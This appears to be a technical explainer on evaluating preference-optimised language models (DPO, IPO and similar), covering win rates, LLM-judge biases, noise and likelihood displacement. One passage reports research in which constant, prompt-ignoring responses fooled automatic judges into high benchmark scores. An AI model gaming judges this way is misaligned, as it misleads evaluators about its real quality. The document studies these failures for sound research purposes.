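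Preference accuracy fails the second requirement because it weights responses by how often they occur in a dataset, not by how often the policy writes them. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, of which everyone prefers A to B and B to C, and the held-out pair contains only A and B:

| | A | B | C | A ranked above B? | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 50% | 10% | No | 50% |
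| After training | 30% | 10% | 60% | Yes | 30.5% |

Training has corrected the ranking and given the pair a positive implicit-reward margin, yet the policy now usually writes the worst response.

Among other things, the theorem leaves open the choice of $h$, which can change which policy ranks higher. Suppose one policy has a 60% chance of winning on every prompt, and another has a 99% chance on half the prompts and 10% on the other half. The first has the higher ordinary win rate (60% against 54.5%). But if $h$ is the log-odds, which under the Bradley–Terry model amounts to comparing average rewards, the second scores much higher.

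Win rate also depends on the choice of judge. If the judge favours long responses, the theorem still selects win rate, but that win rate measures how well responses please that judge. The proof does not show that a particular judge is right, or that the prompts resemble what users will ask.

Prevalence-consistency can also be disputed. A score that averages over single responses cannot reward variety, which is a property of the whole distribution, so a developer of a story-writing tool might reasonably reject the premise. The argument also doesn't cover correctness on a mathematics test, because it concerns only what preference data can justify.

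An internal measure other than win rate could still predict win rate. Zhang and Ranganath cite evidence that accuracy on fixed pairs correlates little with win rate, but that finding is experimental and does not follow from the proof. In their own experiments with online methods, runs with lower training loss tended to have higher win rates.

### How judges go wrong

Early LLM judges were sensitive to the order of the responses. Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders, and GPT-4 was consistent in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Evaluators can easily correct for this by judging both orders and counting a win only if the verdicts agree, or by randomising the order.

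Length bias is harder to deal with, and the recent evidence is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) audited 21 judges on MT-Bench and found a verbosity bias below 0.011 in every one, though it used only one judging prompt. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), which included pairs with one response padded out, three judges favoured the longer response by 0.24 to 0.44, Claude leaned towards the shorter one (−0.12) and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). Developers therefore need to test the judge they use, particularly because preference training often makes responses longer.

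Length-controlled win rates still depend on answer length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested. Formatting also affects scores. When Li and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B for more detail, its Arena-Hard score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. After they controlled for answer length and the density of headings, bold text and lists, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7.

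A judge may also prefer text from its own family of models, but that family may really write better answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) controls for this by comparing the rank each medical answer received from the model that wrote it with the rank the same answer received from outside judges. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect. In contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference in blind judging. Its ten models judged sets of story constraints chosen from a shared list, which carry no writing style. Both results could be explained by judges responding to a familiar style rather than to authorship itself.

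For a developer comparing settings of one method, this bias mostly cancels, since every candidate starts from the same model. The training data are a bigger concern. GPT-4 scored and selected the responses in UltraFeedback's preference pairs (Najafi and Fyshe, 2025, *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*). A policy trained on them may do well with a GPT judge partly because it has learned to produce responses that GPT models rate highly. Using judges from two model families helps. Li and colleagues raised Arena-Hard's rank correlation with human votes from 93.2% to 96.5% by combining GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

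Judges can also be wrong. On *JudgeBench* (2024), a set of response pairs with objectively correct labels, GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's judging prompt picked the right response only 56.6% of the time. Newer judges do better. *Reliability without Validity* reports that kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.61 for GPT-5.4.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) shows that these tests can give high scores to constant responses that ignore the prompt. Such responses obtained a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The cheating was deliberate, and ordinary preference training is unlikely to produce such responses. Still, a developer should read some of the winning responses before trusting a win rate.

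### When external measures disagree

Papers that report results on the same benchmark may use different baselines and judges. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025), for example, uses versions of GPT-4o as both baseline and judge for AlpacaEval 2. *LSC-DPO* (2026) shows how much a change of judge can matter. On Arena-Hard, it used GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4 Turbo to judge the Llama 3 8B models that Meng and colleagues had released with SimPO. Every preference-trained model scored below the supervised fine-tuned model, although they outperform it on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. The paper then left Arena-Hard out of its main evaluation.

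Automatic tests also agree less with human votes over time. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) compared 23 models and found that all the automatic tests correlated less with Chatbot Arena than they had at release. AlpacaEval had one of the largest drops.

The ranking of alignment methods can depend on which quality is measured and which test set is used. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska et al., 2026), an EACL student workshop paper, compared LLaMA-7B models trained with PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO. Llama 3.1 70B judged whether each response was at least as good as a reference response on a given dimension. DPO and KTO were the most factual on unfamiliar prompts, while PPO struck the best balance between concise answers and constructive refusals. DPO was strong on constructive refusals but wrote long answers. On safety, DPO did better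 than PPO on one set of harmful prompts, wrongly complying with 12.6% compared with PPO's 18.0%, but worse on another, with 2.6% compared with 0.4%.

Some of these comparisons are more reliable than others. Human annotators agreed with the judge 98.4% of the time on safety but only 63.2% on conciseness, where agreement by chance would be 50%. The main experiments also used only one small model from 2023.

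Najafi and Fyshe found a similar conflict within single methods. They trained models of four sizes for five epochs with three values of $\beta$. They measured length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2's prompts, against the instruction-tuned starting model, averaged over two judges (GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5). They also measured average accuracy on ten fixed-answer tests of knowledge and common sense. For DPO, the best setting and epoch differed between the two:

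| Model | Best win rate | Win rate where test accuracy peaks | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy where win rate peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 16.3% | 6.2% | 33.1% | 32.8% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 71.8% | 57.1% | 36.6% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.5% | 46.6% | 47.7% | 43.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.5% | 64.0% | 59.2% | 57.4% |

Choosing by test accuracy would lower the win rate by almost 15 points at 360 million parameters and by half a point at 8 billion. The two measures also favored different methods for the 1B model. DPO had the higher peak accuracy (47.7% against 46.7%), while the paper's own method, MMPO, had a much higher peak win rate (67.3% against 51.5%).

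IFEval scores can also diverge from judged quality. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), training on selected data improved scores for knowledge and answer quality, but training on all the data gave better results on IFEval.

### How much of a win rate is noise

If each of $n$ prompts produces a win or a loss, a win rate $p$ has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

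A 65% win rate on 300 prompts has a standard error of about 2.8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 59.6% to 70.4%. A 50% win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 points. *PLC-DPO* (2026) used only the first 200 of those prompts to save money, which raises the standard error to 3.5 points. The binomial formula used here slightly overstates the error when the judge gives probabilities, because they vary less than wins and losses. It would understate the error on Arena-Hard if a developer counted both judgements of each prompt and set $n$ to 1,000, since the two judgements concern the same two responses.

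Comparing two candidates adds their errors together, unless the developer compares them prompt by prompt. Suppose A beats the baseline on 195 of 300 prompts and B on 180, a lead of 5 points. Treating the two results as independent gives the difference a standard error of 3.9 points, so the lead could easily be luck. But suppose A and B have the same result on 249 prompts, A alone wins on 33 and B alone on 18. Those 249 prompts say nothing about which is better, and the paired standard error is

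$$\frac{\sqrt{(33+18) - (33-18)^2/300}}{300} \approx 2.4 \text{ points}$$

The lead is now about 2.1 standard errors on the same data. The developer only has to save the verdict for each prompt.

Responses also vary from one sample to the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example in which a paired comparison with one prediction per question showed a difference of 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each question's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

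None of these calculations covers variation between training runs, which give different policies even when only the random seed changes. In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, one online method had win rates of 69%, 42%, 49% and 69% as $\beta$ rose from 0.001 to 1 in tenfold steps. The standard errors were between 0.9 and 1.5 points, so the choice of prompts can't explain the swings. They attribute results like these largely to how well the optimisation happened to go, and recommend running such methods with several seeds.

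If win rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, a single run tested on 805 prompts estimates the method's average win rate with an error of about 3.5 points. Three runs on the same prompts reduce the error to about 2.5 points. A developer choosing a method for future training runs has to account for seed variance, but one who only has to decide which of two finished checkpoints to release can ignore it, because those policies already exist.

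## How accuracy and margin can rise while generated text gets worse

Preference accuracy and reward margin depend only on the gap between the scores of two responses, while generation depends on the policy's whole distribution, which includes many responses that appear in no preference pair. Training can widen the gap while moving probability to these responses.

### A prompt with four possible outcomes

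Suppose a prompt has only four possible outcomes, and compare two policies trained from the same reference model:

| | Reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Rejected response | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Other good text | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.0798 |
| Gibberish | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Margin (nats) | 0 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| DPO loss with $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
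| KL divergence from the reference (nats) | 0 | 0.19 | 3.83 |

The reference model gives the two responses equal probability, so the raw margin and the implicit-reward margin are the same. Both policies rank the pair correctly. Policy B has the larger margin and the lower loss, but it generates gibberish 90% of the time.

The margin is the logarithm of a ratio, which is 15 for policy A (0.30 to 0.02). A policy that gave the two responses probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.00002 would have the same margin, however the other 99.97% of its probability was distributed. KL divergence distinguishes the two policies, but outside a toy example a developer has to sample from a policy to estimate its KL divergence.

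*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) shows that the problem is general. A preference dataset constrains only the relative probabilities of the responses it contains, which are a tiny fraction of all possible responses. Many policies can therefore reach the same minimum of the loss, including some that put a lot of probability on responses outside the data. In the paper's smallest example, a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset has two comparisons, one favoring the first response over the second and one the reverse. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the first two are equally likely, so a policy that splits its probability evenly between them has the same loss as one that almost always writes the third.

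They also trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences of choices in an artificial decision tree. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC (a method with a hinge loss), both sequences in the pair became less likely, and sequences outside the data gained a substantial share of the probability.

### Where the lost probability goes

In a language model, where the lost probability goes depends on how the model represents the two responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define likelihood displacement as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss also falls. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

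In their simplest experiment, a single prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and each answer was one token long. After a round of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on that prompt alone. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
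|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

Displacement was mostly benign when the two tokens had opposite meanings. When they had similar meanings, the opposite answer often gained.

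A language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector of the same length, and the model computes the token's raw score by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The log-probability margin between two tokens is therefore the difference between their raw scores, and training widens it by pushing the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected token's. This also raises the raw score of every other token whose output vector points that way. If the chosen and rejected tokens are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they have in common, which may include the meaning the developer wanted to reinforce.

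Take a toy model whose hidden state is a single number, with output vectors of +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". "No" minus "Never" is +0.5, so training for "No" over "Never" pushes the hidden state upwards. If it starts at −2 and ends at +1, the probabilities change as follows:

| Hidden state | Yes | No | Never | "No" ranked above "Never"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.5% | 26.8% | 72.7% | No |
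| +1 | 82.1% | 11.1% | 6.7% | Yes |

Ranking accuracy on this pair has gone from 0 to 100%, and the model now usually answers "Yes".

For longer responses, the hidden states at each position matter too. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and the rejected response, the analysis by Razin and colleagues leads to a similarity score for the pair,

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

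and predicts that pairs with higher scores cause more displacement. The derivation assumes that training can adjust hidden states directly, which is a simplification, so they tested the prediction. They took subsets of 512 pairs at five levels of the score and trained on each subset separately. The higher the score, the more log-probability the chosen responses lost, and in the lowest subset they gained. Edit distance, an earlier proposal for spotting such pairs, did not predict the loss.

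Safety training often produces pairs of this kind. Razin and colleagues generated two responses to each unsafe prompt with Llama 3 8B Instruct and had a judge model prefer refusals. The model was already fairly safe, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. DPO reduced the loss, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma 2B's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and both models had similar falls on held-out prompts. Refusal was the only training goal, so a trade-off with helpfulness doesn't explain the falls. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised term to the loss did.

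### Why the two responses move together

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain the joint movement of the two likelihoods through a single training step. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, which lists how much it would change with each weight of the model, and let $g_l$ be the same for the rejected response. A DPO step moves the weights in the direction $g_w - g_l$. To a first approximation, the log-probabilities then change by

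$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w) \approx C\,(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l) \approx C\,(g_w\cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that depends on the learning rate, $\beta$ and the current loss on the pair. Subtracting one change from the other gives $C\lVert g_w - g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative, so a small enough step on a pair always widens its margin. But each response's own change also depends on the other's gradient, through the product $g_w\cdot g_l$. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. With invented numbers and $C = 1$, three things can happen:

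| $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ | $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ | $g_w\cdot g_l$ | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 1 | +3 | −8 | +11 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The margin grows by 3 in both of the lower rows, although both responses become less likely in the middle row and more likely in the bottom row. The bottom row is the dangerous case if the rejected response is, for example, instructions for making a weapon. Yuan and colleagues observe that the rejected gradient is often larger than the chosen one, which leads to the middle row. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries, both log-probabilities fell.

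The product is large when the two responses share many words. They showed this by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the two responses were just "Positive." and "Negative.", the chosen one became more likely. When both continued with "sentiment", the chosen one became less likely, and it fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". Training raises the probability of these shared words after "Positive" and lowers it after "Negative", but the two contexts are so similar that each update largely undoes the other. They prove that if the shared words are already at least as likely in the chosen response as in the rejected one, training lowers their probability overall, so a longer shared ending makes the chosen response's probability fall further.

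However, the chosen token can lose probability even when a pair differs in a single token. The proof that it gains probability in that case assumes that the hidden state is fixed and only the last layer is trained. In the experiments on "Yes" and "No", training could also change the hidden state, and the chosen token lost probability.

### When a falling chosen likelihood is harmless

In the four-outcome example, a policy C could assign probabilities of 0.05 to the chosen response, 0.001 to the rejected one, 0.944 to other good text and 0.005 to gibberish. The chosen response is half as likely as under the reference model, yet 99.4% of what policy C writes is good, compared with 97% for policy A. Policy B has the largest margin, followed by C and then A, but C writes the best text, followed by A and then B. Rejecting every policy that lowers the likelihood of the chosen response would therefore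 rule out C as well as B.

Some fall is to be expected when developers have fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses, which makes those responses roughly a sample of what it writes. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average implicit reward of the chosen responses is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

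which is zero before training and negative for any policy that differs from the reference model, better or worse. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on TL;DR with DPO, IPO and SLiC. Win rates rose at first as the chosen responses lost likelihood, then declined beyond a certain point. Chosen responses lose likelihood in online as well as offline runs. In the same experiments, implicit-reward accuracy had little or no relationship with win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO had a weak positive one, which came entirely from the larger models' being better at both.

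Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in larger models. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, and tried six values of the main hyperparameter for each method. Every 50 steps, they recorded the log-probabilities of the held-out pairs and a win probability on 433 prompts. A reward model calculated the win probability by comparing the policy's responses with those of models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Win probability was often highest in the middle of the likelihood range, not in the runs that made chosen responses most likely and rejected ones least likely. For DPO and IPO, very large margins coincided with declining win probability after about 1,000 steps. A curve with one bend fitted the relationship between chosen likelihood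 and win probability about 25% better than a straight line.

The best likelihood for chosen responses depends on the use. In these runs, policies with lower chosen likelihood wrote more varied text, which helped on open-ended prompts up to a point, while policies with higher chosen likelihood did better on two sets of factual questions. Adding a supervised term to keep chosen responses likely helped only through its effect on that likelihood, and could push it too high. The win probabilities come from a single proprietary reward model, so part of the pattern may reflect that model's biases.

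Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs based on the ten most likely next tokens. In DPO and IPO runs, the entropy of these tokens (how evenly probability is spread among them) first rose and then fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, and the warning sign was a fall in the ten tokens' total probability, meaning the model was choosing unlikely tokens more often. Neither sign catches every failure, because the lost probability can also move to repeated tokens when many hidden states shift in the same way.

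### A reward that does not carry over to new wording

A policy's probability for any response is the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{s}$, where $s$ is the response's implicit reward. If a bad response's implicit reward is mistakenly high, the policy writes that response too often. In policy B, gibberish has an implicit reward of 4.5 nats and the chosen response has −1.6. A held-out pair comparing the two would expose the error, but ordinary preference datasets contain few such pairs. The quality of generated text therefore depends heavily on how accurate the implicit reward is for responses unlike those in the dataset, a question that the original DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues left open.

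In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the implicit reward model with an explicit one, the separate scoring network that RLHF uses. They trained both kinds from the same language models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On other datasets, it was ahead in over 90%. The implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average across five kinds of distribution shift, and 7% lower at worst.

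The difference also affected generated text. Lin and colleagues ran further rounds of DPO on Gemma 2B, labeling new responses from the policy with either the explicit reward model or the implicit reward. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weakness to the implicit reward's sensitivity to wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from the response's final hidden state, which mostly encodes meaning. Training on one pair therefore raises the score of an unseen response if its hidden state resembles the chosen response's more than the rejected one's. The implicit reward is a sum over the response's individual tokens, and the possible tokens at each position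 compete for probability. Making the chosen word more likely can lower the score of an unseen response that expresses the same idea with a different word in the same place.

They demonstrated this with prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. All the chosen responses expressed agreement and all the rejected ones disagreement, in a few fixed wordings. On those wordings, the explicit reward model and the implicit reward were both 100% accurate, even for new prompts. When they paraphrased the responses, the explicit model stayed at 100% and the implicit reward fell to about 2%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so training had made the implicit reward favor disagreement when the responses were worded differently.

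The effect is milder in realistic data. The next table gives average accuracy for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
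| | A different mathematics set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

In the mathematics experiment, accuracy on the dataset's own held-out pairs doesn't reveal the problem. The implicit reward is slightly more accurate than the explicit reward model on those pairs, but close to chance on mathematics from another source. After training on chat, however, the implicit reward was 10 points more accurate on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. For a developer who tests a policy on held-out pairs, the results on reworded responses matter most, because the policy's own responses are also new wordings of familiar kinds of answer.

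A policy can score responses reliably without being able to write good ones. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs about Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The chosen response was a valid route and the rejected one was not. Finding a valid route is hard, although checking one is easy. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the held-out pairs correctly, but the policy generated no valid routes for the networks in the training or test data.

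The same paper proves that an implicit reward can separate all correct responses from all incorrect ones by a margin of $m$ nats even if training multiplies the total probability of correct responses by no more than $e^{m}$. For a margin of 5 nats, that factor is about 148. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy may still do so only about once in 7 billion.

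### Remedies from 2026

Newer methods try to control where the probability goes. Mouiche and Bahi (2026) argue in *Gradient-Gated DPO* that lowering a rejected response's probability does the most damage when that probability is already low. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward in the loss by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the response's typical token probability. With their default settings, the multiplier is about 0.99 when the typical token probability is 0.2 and about 0.08 when it is 0.05, so training largely stops suppressing responses that the policy is already very unlikely to generate.

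They measured the change in log-probability for chosen responses and for unrelated ones, using a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data:

| Method | Change in margin | Change for chosen responses | Change for unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-Shift (an earlier remedy) | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
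| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The two methods with the largest margins suppressed unrelated responses the most. IPO and Gate-DPO had identical margins but very different effects on everything else. The severity of the problem varies. Plain DPO barely changed the probability of the chosen responses in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on the same data.

Mouiche and Bahi also had GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compare responses from models trained with and without the gate. The gated version won more often in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. The comparisons used only 30 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 9 points if each prompt counts once, and the 32 results are not independent. If the advantage is real, the methods with smaller margins produced the better responses. The experiments do not test whether a larger margin goes with better text among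 gated runs.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ComPO, a method that targets pairs whose two responses have similar likelihoods. ComPO makes small random changes to the policy, checks whether each one makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected response less likely, and combines the results into an update. The paper reports better length-controlled win rates than existing methods achieve. The check rules out a policy that suppresses both responses, as policy B does, but not one that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.11, the rejected one 0.0001 and gibberish 0.88.

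An online version of ComPO adds a limit on KL divergence, which it estimates from unlabelled responses that the policy generates during training. In the four-outcome example, this estimate would distinguish policy B (3.83 nats) from policy A (0.19) without a judge. It would not identify the best policy, because policy C is only slightly closer to the reference model than policy A, and an unchanged policy would have the lowest KL divergence.

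## Choosing a checkpoint within one training run

Checkpoints from a single run are the easiest to compare with an internal measure because they share a reference model, a loss and a value of $\beta$. Their margins are therefore on the same scale, and raw and implicit-reward margins differ only by a constant. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), which trains on several preference datasets in turn, keeps the checkpoint with the highest implicit-reward accuracy on held-out pairs, using per-token scores. It breaks ties by the gain in preference accuracy and then by the mean margin. Choosing checkpoints by accuracy works only if accuracy and the quality of the generated text peak at about the same time.

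### How little ranking accuracy moves

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy for a range of released models, including two that they tested before and after DPO. One of their test sets, AlpacaFarm, has votes from four people on each pair.

| Model | Anthropic test pairs, raw | Anthropic test pairs, per token | AlpacaFarm, raw | AlpacaFarm, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B | 46.7% | 51.8% | 41.9% | 53.2% |
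| Tulu 2 7B after DPO | 46.1% | 51.4% | 42.1% | 53.4% |
| Zephyr 7B | 46.2% | 49.5% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Zephyr 7B after DPO | 46.5% | 50.9% | 42.1% | 54.3% |

The largest change is 1.4 points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.6 points for an accuracy near 50% on 1,000 pairs. Measured by accuracy, the start and end of a DPO run look almost the same.

Because each pair had several votes, Chen and colleagues could also calculate the accuracy that perfect training would produce. The two DPO models above and two other preference-trained models, Gemma 7B IT and Llama 2 7B Chat, had raw accuracies of 40–42% and per-token accuracies of 53–54%. With perfect training, their median accuracies over five values of $\beta$ would be 93–99% raw and 73–98% per token. These ideal accuracies are probably too high, because when all four voters agreed, the calculation assumed that about 99.9%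 of people would. At $\beta = 0.1$, that requires a margin of 69 nats. But four voters will agree about half the time even if only 84% of people share their view, and the right margin would then be about 17 nats. Still, this assumption alone can't explain a gap of 19 to 59 points.

The test pairs may not resemble these models' training data, so Chen and colleagues also tracked models on the pairs they were trained on. They ran DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, with three seeds each. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the step with the lowest validation loss. Until then, training had mostly widened the margin on pairs already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later, when validation loss was already rising.

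The reason is the loss threshold that Chen and colleagues prove. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is 20 nats higher than for the chosen one, and $\beta = 0.1$. The policy ranks the pair correctly only once the implicit-reward margin reaches 20 nats, and the loss at that point is

$$-\log\sigma(0.1 \times 20) \approx 0.13$$

The loss therefore has to fall from 0.69 to 0.13 before the ranking changes. Progress also slows as the margin $m$ grows, because the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to $m$ is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m)$. At 20 nats the gradient is about a quarter of its initial size. A policy that had reduced the loss on every pair to 0.60 would have margins of only about 2 nats, enough to correct only the reference model's smallest mistakes.

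A reference error of 20 nats is not unusual. If each token lowers the log-probability by about 1 nat, a chosen response 20 tokens longer than the rejected one is enough to cause it, and the hardest pairs in the experiments were much longer than the easy ones. The problem is more severe for IPO, because if the reference model's error exceeds IPO's target margin, the policy still ranks the pair wrongly when the loss is zero.

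A developer comparing checkpoints would therefore see very small differences in accuracy. The Pythia reference model ranked about 46% of Anthropic's preference pairs correctly, so correcting a tenth of the rest would add at most about 5 percentage points. Over ten checkpoints, that is about half a point each on average.

### Accuracy against win rate

Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate in two experiments. In one, they trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO and evaluated checkpoints from the start of training to the point of lowest validation loss. At each checkpoint, the policy answered 500 prompts from the training data, and GPT-4 compared its answers with the reference model's.

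Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the policy's weights moved further from their starting values, accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. Test loss was still falling at that point, so this was not ordinary overfitting. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy or the lowest validation loss would have chosen one from after win rate peaked.

The other experiment varied how strongly the reference model affects the loss, by multiplying its term by a number $\gamma$:

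$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[M_\theta - \gamma M_{\text{ref}}]\big)$$

Here $M_\theta$ and $M_{\text{ref}}$ are the policy's and reference model's raw margins on the pair. Ordinary DPO has $\gamma = 1$. With $\gamma = 0$ the reference model drops out, and the loss on the 20-nat pair starts at 2.13 instead of 0.69, so training pushes much harder to correct the ranking. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia models with nine values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 2 and took the best model for each. Accuracy and win rate again rose together for models whose weights had stayed close to the reference model's, and moved in opposite directions for models whose weights had moved further. When $\gamma$ was 1.25 or more, the two measures moved in the same direction. Whether they agree therefore depends on how far the policy has moved, not only on how long it has trained.

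Chen and colleagues speculate that increasing the margin too much damages writing ability that the model acquired in pretraining. Their win-rate experiments used one dataset and one model from 2023, and a win rate on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The main comparison used prompts that the model had trained on, although an appendix repeats the measurements on test data. Developers also can't use the result to decide when to stop relying on accuracy, because the distance at which the measures diverged depends on that model's weights, and finding the equivalent for another model would require measuring its win rate.

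### Where in the run win rate peaks

The peak can come very early, as it did in the Pythia summarisation runs of Rafailov and colleagues. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one epoch on about 92,000 pairs, using seven values of $\beta$ for each method (DPO, IPO and SLiC). At four points during the epoch and again at the end, GPT-4 Turbo compared the policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

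For all three methods, win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference model increased. Most 6.9B runs with a weak KL constraint did best within the first quarter of the epoch, after about 23,000 pairs, and then declined as KL divergence kept growing. Because there were so few checkpoints, the true peak could be even earlier. The 1B model moved much further from its reference and over-optimised almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. A smaller experiment with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's data showed the same trend for DPO and SLiC.

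Rafailov and colleagues fitted these results with a curve from earlier research on reward models in RLHF,

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $R$ is quality, measured here by win rate, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The error of the fit was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, although a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. The curve peaks at $d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$. A policy that stops at half that distance has 85% of the peak value of $R$, and one that goes to twice the distance has 61%. If the curve is right, stopping too early costs less than stopping equally far too late. However, $a$ and $b$ differ between models, so a developer can't know $d^*$ without first measuring some win rates.

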